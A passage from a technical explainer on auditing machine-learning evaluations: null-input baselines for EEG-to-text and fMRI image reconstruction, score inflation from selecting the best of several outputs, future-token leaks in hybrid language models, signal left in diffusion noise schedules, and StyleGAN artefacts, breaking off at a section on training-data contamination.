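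The generated sentences show the same thing. One review in the test set calls a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the models trained on EEG and on noise produced the same jumble, which included several correct words. Without it, the EEG model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the noise model wrote about a man who studied at the University of Virginia. Without teacher forcing, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading, probably because many of the Wikipedia sentences are about people's lives.

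Jo and colleagues also tested two other pretrained language models, PEGASUS and T5, and a second selection of the data. Only T5 without teacher forcing showed any hint of a signal. It scored highest on real EEG in both selections, with 16.64 against 15.42 to 15.95 for the other combinations in one selection, and 16.76 against 15.70 to 16.26 in the other. The differences are weak evidence because they are about a point or less and are reported without a margin of error.

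Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers stop relying on teacher forcing in evaluation, report their methods openly and routinely include a noise baseline. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) also examines whether these models learn from EEG or only memorise patterns.

### Evidence of a real signal in EEG

EEG may contain information about language despite the results on ZuCo. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results are partly due to the dataset. EEG changes from hour to hour with fatigue, attention and electrode position, and people in ZuCo don't read the same sentence repeatedly across sessions. A model therefore has little chance to learn which part of the signal is related to the sentence.

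They first compared eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically significant difference between performance with EEG as input and performance with noise. They then built a new dataset, COFETT, from two people in 32 sessions over eight days. In each trial, a participant read a Chinese sentence word by word and then recalled it silently. Sentences in the first half of the experiment appeared four times each, and those in the second half appeared 16 times each.

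They also had the models turn the EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning, instead of writing the sentence. The score is the correlation between this embedding and one that a language model computes from the text. EEGPT, a large model pretrained on EEG, scored 0.171 on real recordings and 0.065 on noise. The other seven models also scored higher on EEG than on noise. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, EEGPT's score on EEG fell to 0.070, so the advantage almost disappeared.

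In Zhang, Bao and colleagues' experiment, the training and test recordings came from different sessions but contained the same sentences, so the models only had to recognise familiar sentences. The researchers take the result as evidence that decoding text from EEG is feasible, but it doesn't show that models can decode new sentences. When they scored EEGPT's written output on the new data, its BLEU-1 was 16.23 with EEG input and 16.04 with noise.

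For all eight models, the published embedding score on noise is the same on COFETT as on ZuCo, to a hundredth of a percentage point. COFETT is in Chinese and ZuCo is in English, so separate measurements would be unlikely to agree this closely for every model. The noise baseline may therefore not have been measured separately on COFETT, in which case the gap between EEG and noise is less certain than it looks.

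The study also compares pairs of recordings directly, without a language model. For the same person on different days, the average similarity was 18.3% when the sentence was the same and 17.7% when it was different. For recordings made close together in time, the figures were 21.7% and 21.5%. Between different people, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less similar (14.3%) than recordings of different ones (14.8%). The sentence therefore leaves at most a very small trace, and the time of recording affects similarity much more.

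If sentences tended to come up at similar points in different sessions, a model could match them partly by signs of fatigue in the EEG. Using random noise as the null input removes those signs along with everything else, so better performance on EEG than on noise cannot show whether the model used signs of fatigue or brain activity related to the sentence. A better control would give the model EEG that the same person produced at a similar point in a session while recalling a different sentence.

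### Pictures from brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in blood flow, and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Systems that reconstruct pictures from fMRI usually have two parts. A translator, often a linear regression, predicts features of the picture from the voxel values. A generator turns these features into an image. In recent systems, the generator is a diffusion model that produces realistic images whatever features it receives.

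*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both rely on features from CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common form. Their developers had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains up to 30,000 brain recordings per person. On NSD, the reconstructions captured the subject of most pictures, and Brain-Diffuser's also captured most of the layout.

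Shirakawa and colleagues then applied both systems to Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from categories absent from the training set. The systems still produced realistic images, but these no longer matched what the person had seen, even when it was a simple geometric shape.

An older and simpler method, iCNN, gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets. The Deeprecon recordings therefore contain usable information about the pictures, even though there are only about 8,000 per person, and the two newer systems failed to use it. The comparison involves one person from each dataset and relies largely on judging images by eye.

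For the null-input test, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, independently of the other voxels. This kept each voxel's range of values but removed any relation to the pictures. They fed the shuffled data to StableDiffusionReconstruction, generated five images for each target picture and kept the one most similar to the target. Many of these images were still convincing.

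### Choosing the best of several attempts

The selection step came from the original study of StableDiffusionReconstruction, whose authors also generated five images per picture and showed the most similar one. To see how much this can achieve, suppose an image passes a test if it resembles the target more than it resembles some other picture. An image unrelated to either passes half the time. The probability that at least one of five independent images passes is

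1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

so an image with no information about the target appears to succeed 97% of the time. On a harder test, which a random image passes one time in ten, the best of five passes 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the time.

The five images from a real system are not fully independent, because they share the same predicted features. If they were identical, selection would make no difference, so the true chance level lies between 50% and 97%. An auditor can measure this level directly by giving the null input the same number of attempts and the same selection rule.

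Selection is also a channel, because whoever picks the image has to look at the target. Choosing one of five images can pass on at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits about the target, whereas naming one of 40 equally common categories takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. Brain-Diffuser's developers avoided the problem in a later report by generating five images and choosing three at random.

### Why almost any brain data gives a plausible picture

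Selection works only if at least one of the attempts is close to the target. Shirakawa and colleagues found that this is likely on NSD, because its pictures are not very diverse. When they plotted the CLIP text features, the pictures fell into about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each one. Test pictures fell into the same clusters as training pictures and often had nearly the same composition.

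The translator makes this worse. Let X be the matrix of brain recordings in the training set, with one row per recording, and Y the matrix of the matching picture features. Ridge regression, the type of linear regression in question, computes the weights

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how strongly the method keeps the weights small. For a new recording x, the predicted features are

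ŷ = Wᵀx = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures. The recording affects only the coefficients m₁ to m_N, so every prediction is a weighted sum of training pictures, whatever the recording contains. If the training pictures showed only giraffes and tennis matches, the predictions would be mixtures of giraffe features and tennis features. A recording of someone looking at a triangle would still produce one of these mixtures, and the generator would turn it into a realistic photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

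The formula alone doesn't prove a collapse. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, points out that the weighted-sum form strictly limits predictions only if there are fewer training pictures than feature dimensions. In practice, the limit comes from λ, which pushes predictions towards the main directions in which the training pictures differ. If the pictures form clusters, those directions run between the clusters.

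In a test on real data, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training set and used the translator to predict the features of pictures from that cluster. The predicted features fell into other clusters, and accuracy at identifying the right cluster was often 0%. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, the translator identified new clusters once the training set contained enough different ones. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so a dataset doesn't have to cover the whole feature space.

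The generator also has limits. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave it the true features of a picture instead of predicted ones, both systems returned images that were similar in meaning but looked different. So even a perfect translator could not have made these systems reproduce what a person saw.

### Scores that reward knowing the category

The standard score for brain reconstructions is pairwise identification, which measures how often a reconstruction resembles its target more than it resembles another test picture. A system that knows only the category can do very well. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories. If the other picture comes from the same category, the system is right half the time. If it comes from a different one, the system is right with probability q. For a large test set, the accuracy is

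Acc = (1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With q = 1, this gives 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and almost 99% for 40. In the cluster-removal experiment, pairwise accuracy often stayed above 50% even where the translator never found the right cluster.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose a measure based on null inputs, which they call the neural dependence of a reconstruction method:

Λ = (average score with the real recording) − (average score with a null recording)

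The normalised version divides this by how far the real score lies above chance:

Λ̃ = Λ / (average score with the real recording − chance score)

The null is a recording from another trial of the same experiment, and the generator uses the same random seeds for it as for the original recording. The other trial must involve a different picture, and in one of the two variants that picture must come from the same category as the original.

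Suppose a method scores 80% on a test where chance is 50%. It scores 60% when given recordings from arbitrary other trials and 76% when given recordings from the same category. Then Λ̃ is 20/30 ≈ 0.67 for the first null and 4/30 ≈ 0.13 for the second. Together, these results divide the 30 points above chance into 10 that required no matching recording, 16 that came from the category, and only 4 that depended on the particular picture.

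Zhang, Liang and Zhou present Λ̃ as a diagnostic quantity that nobody has yet validated on independent data. Λ̃ is undefined if the real score is not above chance, exceeds 1 if the null scores below chance, and is negative if the null scores higher than the real recording. A positive value for the same-category null doesn't prove that the visible detail is correct, because it can also come from a leak that the null doesn't remove. In one dataset of imagined pictures, a letter on the screen tells participants what to imagine, so a system trained on those recordings could respond to the letter. Of ten studies checked in the review, one reports a suitable control in full and five report one in part.

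Some published tests already come close to the first variant. In experiments that the review compiles, 500 people tried to pick the correct reconstruction of a picture that a participant had seen. The wrong option was an image the same system had made from a different brain recording, so both options looked equally realistic. For five systems, the raters chose correctly 75% to 84% of the time, which shows that their output does depend on the brain data. For StableDiffusionReconstruction, the figure was 49.6%, no different from chance.

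Even the five better results could come largely from telling simple shapes from complex scenes. The test had six of each. If the wrong options came from both groups, a system that could make only that distinction would score about 77%.

### Questions about images, without the image

An auditor can apply the same procedure to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image, by removing the image and keeping the question and answer options. A model may still answer correctly because general knowledge is enough ("What colour is the banana?"), because the wrong options are implausible, or because the question was in its training data.

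Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the images and 50% without them. Chance is 25%, so without the images the model keeps 25 of its 45 points above chance. By the formula for Λ̃, only 20/45 ≈ 44% of its above-chance performance depends on the images. If this share is small, the benchmark mostly measures something other than vision, and a newer model may score higher without interpreting images better.

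How the auditor removes the image affects the result. A model that receives no image may refuse to answer, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to its ability to answer. The auditor can instruct it to choose the most likely option anyway. A grey rectangle gives the model an image, but one that may be unlike anything in its training data. An image from another question is realistic, but it may mislead the model and push the score below what it would get by guessing from the text. If these versions produce different scores, the highest is the best available estimate of how well the model can score without the right image.

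Auditors can also apply the test to single questions. If several models answer a question correctly without the image, the benchmark's developers can remove or rewrite that question. With four options, a model that guesses will get a quarter of the questions right, so one model's correct answer is not a good reason to discard a question. Three models that guess independently would all be right only 1.6% of the time.

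### Which null to use

Each null input removes some information and keeps the rest, so it tests a particular claim.

| Null input | What it keeps | What a lower score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Format and length | The model uses some property of real inputs, or noise disrupts it |
| Each voxel shuffled across trials | The range of values of each voxel | The model uses patterns across voxels or their match with the target |
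| A complete input from another item | Everything except the match with the target | The model uses something that differs between items, perhaps only the category |
| A complete input from the same category | The category as well | The model uses detail within the category |

Random numbers are easy to produce but can give a misleading result in either direction. If the noise has one set of numbers per word, as the EEG does, it still reveals how many words the sentence has. Noise can also harm performance. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* describes text classifiers that also receive EEG. Replacing the EEG with noise made them worse than text-only models in all cases but one. A model with EEG could therefore beat the noise baseline without learning anything from EEG, so the fairer comparison is with text-only models. Some EEG frequency bands did clearly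 better than noise, and for sentiment analysis the models with EEG often beat the text-only ones as well.

When the auditor retrains the model, the null data should keep the properties of the real signal and break only its match with the labels. *Brain-to-text*, a study that decodes speech from recordings made on the surface of the brain, shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The shifted recordings keep the rhythms and amplitudes of real brain activity, and each label is as common as before. The resulting score measures how well the dictionary and the language model perform when the brain signal is realistic but no longer matches the labels.

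A claim about fine detail, such as the layout of a particular photograph, requires a null from the same category. The weaker claim that a system uses brain data at all requires only a complete recording from another item. An auditor who can run several nulls learns more by comparing them, as in the invented example for Λ̃.

### What equal scores leave open

If a model scores the same on real and null inputs, it did not need the input for that score, but the comparison doesn't show where the score came from. In the EEG case, BART could have produced correct words using the true previous words, its general knowledge of English, the typical content of the training sentences, or copies of test sentences in its pretraining data. A programming error that exposed the next word would give the same result. Jo and colleagues kept test sentences out of the ZuCo training set, so the model could not have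 learned them there, but ruling out copies in the pretraining data takes a separate search.

An auditor can identify a route by blocking it while keeping the null input in place. Without teacher forcing, BART's BLEU-1 on noise fell from 39.69 to 14.22, so most of the score probably came from the true previous words that teacher forcing supplies. In the runs without teacher forcing, Jo and colleagues also had the model compare several candidate sentences at a time and penalized repetition, which may also have affected the size of the drop.

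Equal scores also don't prove that the input is uninformative. A model may fail to learn from a good signal, or the true previous words may already supply everything the signal could add. None of the four combinations of EEG and noise is a positive control, so they can't show whether the model would have used a clear signal. It might not have, because the training adjusted the weights in very small steps, which may leave a new encoder little changed.

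If a model scores the same on EEG as on noise, an auditor could check whether it can use information in its input by adding a faint code for each word to the EEG features and strengthening the code until the score improves. If even a strong code makes no difference, the fault lies in the model or its training, and the equal scores are little evidence about the EEG. If a weak code improves the score, the equal scores are much better evidence that the recordings held little the model could use.

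## Leaks in the model's architecture and training procedure

Evaluators who used teacher forcing gave the EEG-to-text models most of the answer. A model can also obtain information it should not have through its own computation, even if the data is clean and nobody supplies the answer. Such leaks do not always raise a score. Researchers noticed some of them because they made the output visibly worse.

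### Future tokens in language models

Kim and colleagues audit autoregressive language models for a property they call prefix invariance. Let h_ℓ(x)[t] be the activations of layer ℓ at position t when the model reads the text x. If the texts x and x′ have the same tokens at positions 1 to t, then

h_ℓ(x)[t] = h_ℓ(x′)[t] for every layer ℓ

In other words, changing a later token must not alter anything the model computes at an earlier position.

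In a standard language model, positions exchange information only in the attention layers, where a mask blocks every connection from a later position to an earlier one. Engineers therefore often check only the mask. Many newer models combine attention with other mechanisms, such as state-space layers, which carry a running summary through the text and have no mask to check.

The test for prefix invariance needs only two runs of the model:

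1. Generate a random text of T tokens, copy it, and replace the last token of the copy with a different one.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the output of every layer. Turn off the cache, which stores earlier results, so that both runs follow the same path through the code.
3. For each layer, compute Δ_ℓ, the largest absolute difference between the two runs at positions 1 to T − 1. The last position does not count, because its token really did change.
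4. Report the first layer where Δ_ℓ exceeds a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶. If there is none, report the model as clean.

The first layer where the two runs differ matters because a leak in one layer normally alters all the layers after it. In a correct model, the difference is usually exactly zero, since both runs do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Kim and colleagues compared the outputs of four clean models bit by bit and found no difference. Any threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ gave the same verdicts in their tests.

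The test located all 192 planted faults. The team had planted eight types of fault, each in an early, a middle and a late layer of each of eight models. Some types mixed in the output of the next position, some added an average or maximum over the whole text, and others normalised each position with statistics from the whole text or added a running sum that started at the end.

They also ran simpler checks on 96 faults in four of these models.

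| Check | Faults detected | Right layer identified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every layer in two runs | 96 | 96 | 2 forward passes |
| Compare only the final output in two runs | 96 | 0 | 2 forward passes |
| Replace the last token three times, compare final outputs | 96 | 0 | 4 forward passes |
| Trace gradients back to future positions | 96 | 96 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Shuffle the second half, compare the loss on the first half | 71 | 0 | 2 forward passes |
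| Inspect the attention masks | 0 | 0 | None |

Comparing final outputs detected every fault, so an engineer who only wants to know whether a model leaks doesn't need to compare every layer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and claim that comparing layers helps only in locating the fault. Gradients locate it equally well, but they use more memory and require every operation to be differentiable. A gradient can also be zero at a point where the output still depends on the input.

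The shuffling test missed most of its 25 cases because it leaves the tokens in the first half unchanged. If a fault exposes only the next token, predictions in the first half depend on other tokens in that half, so the loss doesn't change and no threshold can reveal the fault.

Mask inspection found none of the 192 faults planted across the eight models, and could not have, because each fault altered a layer's output and left the mask untouched. The result proves that a model can leak while its mask is correct, but it doesn't indicate how often real faults would show up in a mask. One of the three bugs that led Kim and colleagues to develop the test was a hand-written attention layer with the wrong causal condition, which is much closer to the kind of fault mask inspection is meant to detect.

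### A fault in two released models

The real fault Kim and colleagues found is in the state-space layers of two hybrid models, Zyphra's Zamba2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. These layers use the Mamba-2 design, in which each token scales down the running state and then adds to it. Processing one token at a time would be slow, so the algorithm in *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* splits the text into chunks. It first computes each chunk's output and state from that chunk's own tokens, then combines the states so that each chunk's output also reflects the earlier chunks.

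Suppose a text has three chunks, A, B and C. Let S_A be the state that chunk A produces by itself, and let d_B be the fraction of an incoming state that survives chunk B. The correct starting states are

start of B = S_A
start of C = S_B + d_B · S_A

The code for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H in transformers, a widely used software library for running models, adds up the right products along the wrong axis. *modular zamba2*, an unofficial copy of the library's code for Zamba2, contains the lines that Kim and colleagues blame. Working through them gives

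start of B = (1 + d_B + d_B · d_C) · S_A
start of C = (1 + d_C) · S_B

The factor d_B depends on every token in chunk B, and d_C depends on every token in chunk C. The model's output at the beginning of B therefore depends on later tokens in B and C. Chunk A is unaffected because its initial state is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

The derivation also explains why the leak is hard to turn into a better score. Future tokens act only through a few scaling factors, so they do not reveal the next word directly. The state-space layer at C also loses all information from A, although attention layers elsewhere in the model can still access it. If the developers trained these models with correct code, the weights were never trained to use the extra factors, and the fault probably hurts performance more than it helps. Kim and colleagues measured how much the outputs changed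 but did not measure the effect on benchmark scores.

They found the Zamba2 fault first, then compared all six implementations of this algorithm in the library. Two used the wrong axis, in identical lines of code. From this they predicted, before running Nemotron-H, that it would leak too, and it did. Changing the last token of a 128-token text had no effect on earlier positions, but in a 192-token text it altered them by up to 0.74. In Zamba2, changing token 400 of a 512-token text altered the output from position 256 onwards. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 256 as Zamba2's default chunk length.

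The fault appears only in texts at least two tokens longer than a chunk, because the second chunk must contain both the changed token and an earlier one. Accordingly, Zamba2 showed no leak at 257 tokens but leaked at 320. An auditor should look up a model's chunk length and the width of any attention window before choosing the text length T.

Several checks support the diagnosis. Running Zamba2 twice on the same text gave identical results, which rules out random variation between runs. A version with random weights leaked from the same position, so the cause is in the code rather than the learned weights. Replacing the faulty lines with the reference version reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models.

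*The Mask Is Not the Model* is a preprint, so outside confirmation matters. The code in *modular zamba2* supports its account of the cause. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has a copy of NVIDIA's own code for a newer model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and that code adds along the correct axis. This suggests that the error arose when someone adapted the code for the library, although the newer model's code may differ from the original Nemotron-H code. Kim and colleagues submitted a fix for Zamba2 to the library, but it is unclear whether the maintainers have accepted it.

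The affected code runs only when faster compiled routines are missing, for example on a computer without a suitable graphics processor. The team did not test the compiled routines, which a commercial service would probably use. They also could not plant faults in some of the released models that passed, so those results lack a positive control. The two faulty models share the same lines of code, so they count as one error and can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

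### Rounding errors that look like leaks

Two other models, Granite 4.0 and Jamba, showed differences of about 10⁻⁵. Differences this small can arise from rounding, for instance if changing one token alters the order in which the software adds numbers for other tokens.

Kim and colleagues added noise of increasing size to one token's internal representation and measured the effect on earlier positions to distinguish leaks from rounding. As the noise grew from 10⁻⁴ to 1, the effect in Zamba2 rose about 300-fold, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.5 × 10⁻³, while the effect in Granite stayed between 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The team attributed the effects in both Granite and Jamba to rounding and rejected them as leaks.

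The result for Jamba is less certain. Its earlier positions did not change for noise up to 10⁻², then changed by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at both 0.1 and 1. Rounding would produce such a step, but two nonzero readings are weak evidence. Repeating the test with 64-bit numbers would help distinguish rounding from a real leak, because rounding errors would shrink by a factor of several hundred million while a leak would stay about the same size.

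Numerical precision also limits how weak a leak the test can locate. In one small model, Kim and colleagues planted a leak that added a fraction ε of the average over the whole text. With 32-bit numbers and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴, they could identify the leaking layer down to ε = 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻¹¹, rounding removed the leak from that layer's output. With 64-bit numbers, they could identify the layer down to at least 10⁻¹³.

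### Brightness left in the noise of diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images starting from pure noise, so the noisiest examples in its training should also be pure noise. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu et al., 2023) showed that in common systems these examples still contain some of the original image.

Training mixes each picture x₀ with random noise ε:

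x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step t runs from 1 to T, usually 1,000. The noise schedule sets ᾱ_t, which falls as t rises. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t), and its value at the last step is the terminal signal-to-noise ratio. In Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, this is 0.0047 rather than zero, and the last step is

x_T = 0.068265 · x₀ + 0.997667 · ε

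At any single point, the noise is nearly 15 times as strong as the picture, so x_T looks like pure noise. An average over many points is a different matter. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which for a 512 × 512 image has four channels of 64 × 64 values. The average of 4,096 independent noise values has a standard deviation of

0.997667 / √4096 ≈ 0.0156

If the values in a channel of x₀ average 1, the picture contributes 0.0683 to the channel's mean in x_T. This is 4.4 standard deviations above zero, so an ordinary average is enough to detect it. Averaging does not reveal fine detail, which varies from place to place and cancels out. A larger picture leaks more under the same schedule. With channels of 128 × 128 values, the same mean would be almost nine standard deviations above zero.

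The formula used earlier for codes in images, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel, also gives the size of this leak in bits. If channel means vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 1, then x_T carries about ½ log₂(1 + 4.4²) ≈ 2.2 bits about each mean. This is far less than the information in a picture, but enough to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

The leak makes generated pictures worse by pushing them towards medium brightness. During training, the model can lower its loss by using the mean of x_T to predict a picture's overall brightness and colour. During generation, x_T is pure noise with a mean close to zero, so the model predicts medium brightness. Random variation in the noise rarely shifts the prediction to a very dark or very bright picture, because a deviation of 0.0156 corresponds to a channel mean of only 0.0156 / 0.0683 ≈ 0.23 in the picture. Later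 steps start from the output of earlier ones and keep the same mean.

According to Lin and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's images had an average brightness near 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, even with prompts such as "Solid black color". A channel that is open in both training and testing raises the model's score. This channel is open only in training, so the model learns to rely on a signal that is missing when it is used.

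The sampling procedure made the leak worse. To save time, a sampler usually runs only some of the 1,000 steps. With ten steps, the standard version of the DDIM sampler uses steps 901, 801 and so on down to 1. It gives the model pure noise at step 901, though training examples at that step contained even more of the picture. Under Stable Diffusion's schedule, the coefficient of x₀ at that step is about 0.12, so a channel mean of 1 would stand out by more than seven standard deviations.

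An auditor can detect the leak without running the model by calculating √ᾱ_T from the noise schedule and checking whether it is nonzero. To see whether the model uses the leaked mean, the auditor can add a small constant to the starting noise and check whether the brightness or colour of the finished picture shifts with it.

The repair rescales the schedule so that the last step contains no signal. Writing a_t for √ᾱ_t, the new values are

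new a_t = a₁ · (a_t − a_T) / (a₁ − a_T)

This leaves the first step unchanged and makes the last one exactly zero, but it also requires changing what the model predicts. Many diffusion models predict the noise, but when the input is pure noise, the model can copy it without learning anything about pictures. Lin and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict v_t = a_t · ε − √(1 − a_t²) · x₀, which at the last step is x₀ with its sign reversed. They also made the sampler start at the last step and reduced the strength of the technique that makes pictures follow the prompt, because it tended to overexpose pictures under the new schedule.

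They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with these changes, and trained an unchanged copy on the same data for comparison. The repaired model could produce solid black and white backgrounds. On 10,000 captions, its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones (lower is better), was 21.66, compared with 22.96 for the unchanged copy. Because the repaired model includes all four changes, the FID comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from closing the leak, and the brightness results are more direct evidence of the leak's effect.

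Some developers had used a simpler remedy called offset noise, which adds a random shift to a whole channel during training. With a typical shift of 0.1, the noise in the channel mean rises from 0.0156 to about 0.10, and a channel mean of 1 stands out by only 0.7 standard deviations. The picture is still present in x_T, but the channel mean is no longer a reliable signal. Lin and colleagues object that offset noise can make pictures darker or brighter than those in the training data.

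### Copying the picture in image-to-video models

An image-to-video model turns a picture and a written prompt into a short video that begins with the picture. Many are diffusion models that receive the clean picture alongside the noisy video. In training, the picture is the first frame of the video the model has to restore.

When the noise is heavy, the clean picture is a much better guide to the video than the noisy frames are. Most frames resemble the first one, so the model can reduce its loss by copying the picture instead of working out how the scene moves. The resulting video has little motion. Researchers call this overreliance on the picture conditional image leakage. The designers meant the picture to set the first frame and the appearance of the scene, not to substitute for the later frames.

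Ge, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlashI2V*, argue that this copying also makes models generalise badly. They could not obtain the training data of existing models, so they trained their own model from the small text-to-video model Wan-T2V-1.3B, supplying the clean picture in the usual way. They then cut the generated videos into consecutive segments and compared each segment with real video using Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a video counterpart of FID.

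The beginning of a generated video should be closest to the real video, because the picture fixes the first frame, and later segments should drift away. The distance did rise over time on videos similar to the training data, but on videos from other sources it was high from the start. This is evidence of poor generalisation, but it does not show that copying is the cause, since almost any model does worse on unfamiliar material. A more direct test would take two real videos that begin with nearly the same frame and then move differently, add heavy but not total noise to both, and check whether the model's predictions differ as the videos do.

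The repairs all make the picture harder to copy when the video is very noisy. Stable Video Diffusion, an early image-to-video model, adds a little noise to the picture. Zhao and colleagues (2024) vary the amount of that noise with the diffusion step during training, and begin generation at a step where the video is less noisy. Adaptive Low-pass Guidance, a 2025 method by Choi and colleagues, requires no new training. It gives the model a blurred version of the picture at the noisiest steps, so the model can copy the broad layout but not the detail.

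FlashI2V no longer supplies the complete clean picture as a separate input. Let x be the encoded video, ε the noise and s the encoded picture. At noise level t, from 0 to 1, the model's main input is

z_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε − φ(s)

where φ is a small network that learns how to encode the picture. The model has to predict ε − x, just as it did when it generated video from text alone. At t = 1, the input is ε − φ(s), so the model must recover the picture from a mixture with noise before it can copy anything. Fine detail is hard to recover this way. Ge and colleagues therefore add a second input that contains the strength of the picture's high frequencies but not their phases, which determine where edges lie.

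They report that FlashI2V had the lowest distance overall and was the only approach they compared whose distance followed the same pattern on familiar and unfamiliar videos. On VBench-I2V, a public benchmark, it scored 53.01 for dynamic degree, a measure of how much motion the videos contain. Wan2.1-I2V-14B and CogVideoX1.5-5B scored lower, although they have roughly ten and four times as many parameters.

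The comparison of dynamic degree is weak evidence about the leak, because the models had different training data and a model could also score well by adding motion that does not suit the scene. The claim that FlashI2V fundamentally prevents copying is too strong. Nothing in the formula limits the size of φ(s), so training could make the encoded picture strong enough to stand out from the noise. Even a weak φ(s) would reveal averages over large areas, for the same reason that brightness survives in Stable Diffusion's noise. The results suggest that training did not lead to much copying in this model, but the design doesn't guarantee that outcome.

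### StyleGAN's droplets

StyleGAN, an image generator from NVIDIA, produced realistic faces that often contained a small blemish resembling a water droplet. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2020) traced these droplets to the generator's feature maps, the grids of numbers its layers compute while producing an image. The droplets first appeared in the maps at a resolution of about 64 × 64 and grew stronger at higher resolutions, even when they were hard to see in the finished image.

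The suspected cause is a step that normalises each feature map separately:

output = s · (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that map, and s and b set its new scale and offset. Dividing by σ removes any information carried by the relative strengths of the maps. The generator computes s and b without access to the map, so they cannot restore that information.

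A spike can get this information past the normalisation. Suppose a 64 × 64 map has ordinary values with a standard deviation of 1, and one point has the much larger value H. Then

σ² ≈ 1 + H² / 4096

With H = 64, σ is about 1.4, and dividing by it reduces the ordinary values to 71% of their size. With H = 640, σ is about 10, and they shrink to 10%. The generator can set the strength of the signal everywhere else in the map by varying the height of the spike, but the spike damages one spot.

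To test this explanation, Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation step from the generator and trained it again. The droplets disappeared, as expected if the spikes served to get signal strength past normalisation, but removing a step from a network also changes other things about training. Further support comes from the rare pictures where the droplet failed to form. Facial features became too strong in the normalised maps and the final picture was badly corrupted, so the generator evidently depended on the spike. An auditor could test the explanation more directly by erasing the spike from a trained generator's map just before normalisation and checking whether the other values grow by the predicted factor.

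Removing normalisation altogether would also have weakened StyleGAN's control over style, so Karras and colleagues replaced it. The new method divides the layer's weights by the expected standard deviation of its output, calculated from the weights alone. A spike in the feature map cannot change that divisor, so producing one no longer helps the generator. The droplets vanished but FID stayed almost the same, so an auditor who relied on FID would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the original model.

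The droplets differ from the other leaks in this section because the spike carries no answer the model was supposed to predict. They are still useful to auditors because they show that a model can learn to bypass a barrier during training if the blocked information helps lower the loss.

### Exact and statistical tests

An exact test is possible when one quantity must not depend on another. For example, activations at earlier positions must not depend on later tokens, and the last step of a noise schedule must not contain any of the image. A single reproducible violation proves a fault, unless it is a rounding error.

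Conditional image leakage doesn't allow such a test, because the video is supposed to depend on the picture. An auditor has to decide how much dependence is too much, and compare averages over many videos. The droplets are an intermediate case, because researchers can calculate whether a spike changes σ but need experiments to establish whether a generator relies on spikes.

Statistical tests are also much less sensitive than comparing activations. Suppose a leak raises accuracy on a benchmark from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the gain would be too small to distinguish from random variation. If the models with and without the leak answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 20,000 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing activations can reveal a far weaker dependence with just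 two texts.

However, an exact result applies only to the code that the test ran. Kim and colleagues turn off the cache, so their test would miss a fault like the one that developers fixed in the library's code for Qwen3.5, another language model. *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* explains that some layers used the stored state only when the model processed one new token at a time. When it processed several together, those layers started again from zero, so the output at a position could depend on whether later tokens were in the same batch.

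Comparing cached with uncached outputs can catch this kind of fault, but even a correct model may not give a difference of exactly zero, because the two methods round differently. Kim and colleagues found a difference of 0.000185 in a correct model, which would have been a false alarm at their threshold of 0.0001. The faults they planted produced differences of around 10, so a higher threshold would have separated them from rounding error, but an auditor would have to choose that threshold for each model and level of precision.

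An exact test also does not measure harm. The difference of 0.011 in Zamba2's output proves that future tokens affect earlier positions, but it does not show whether the model writes worse text or scores differently on a benchmark. To find out, an auditor would have to run the same benchmark with the faulty and the corrected code, using texts longer than a chunk, and compare the scores statistically.

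## Searching the training data for test answers and copies

Even when a model's code is correct and its input is clean, its test score can be misleading if the training data contained test questions, answers or close variants. This is called contamination. An auditor who has the training data can search it for test items. Otherwise, the auditor must infer what the data contained from the model's behaviour.

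### Matching words

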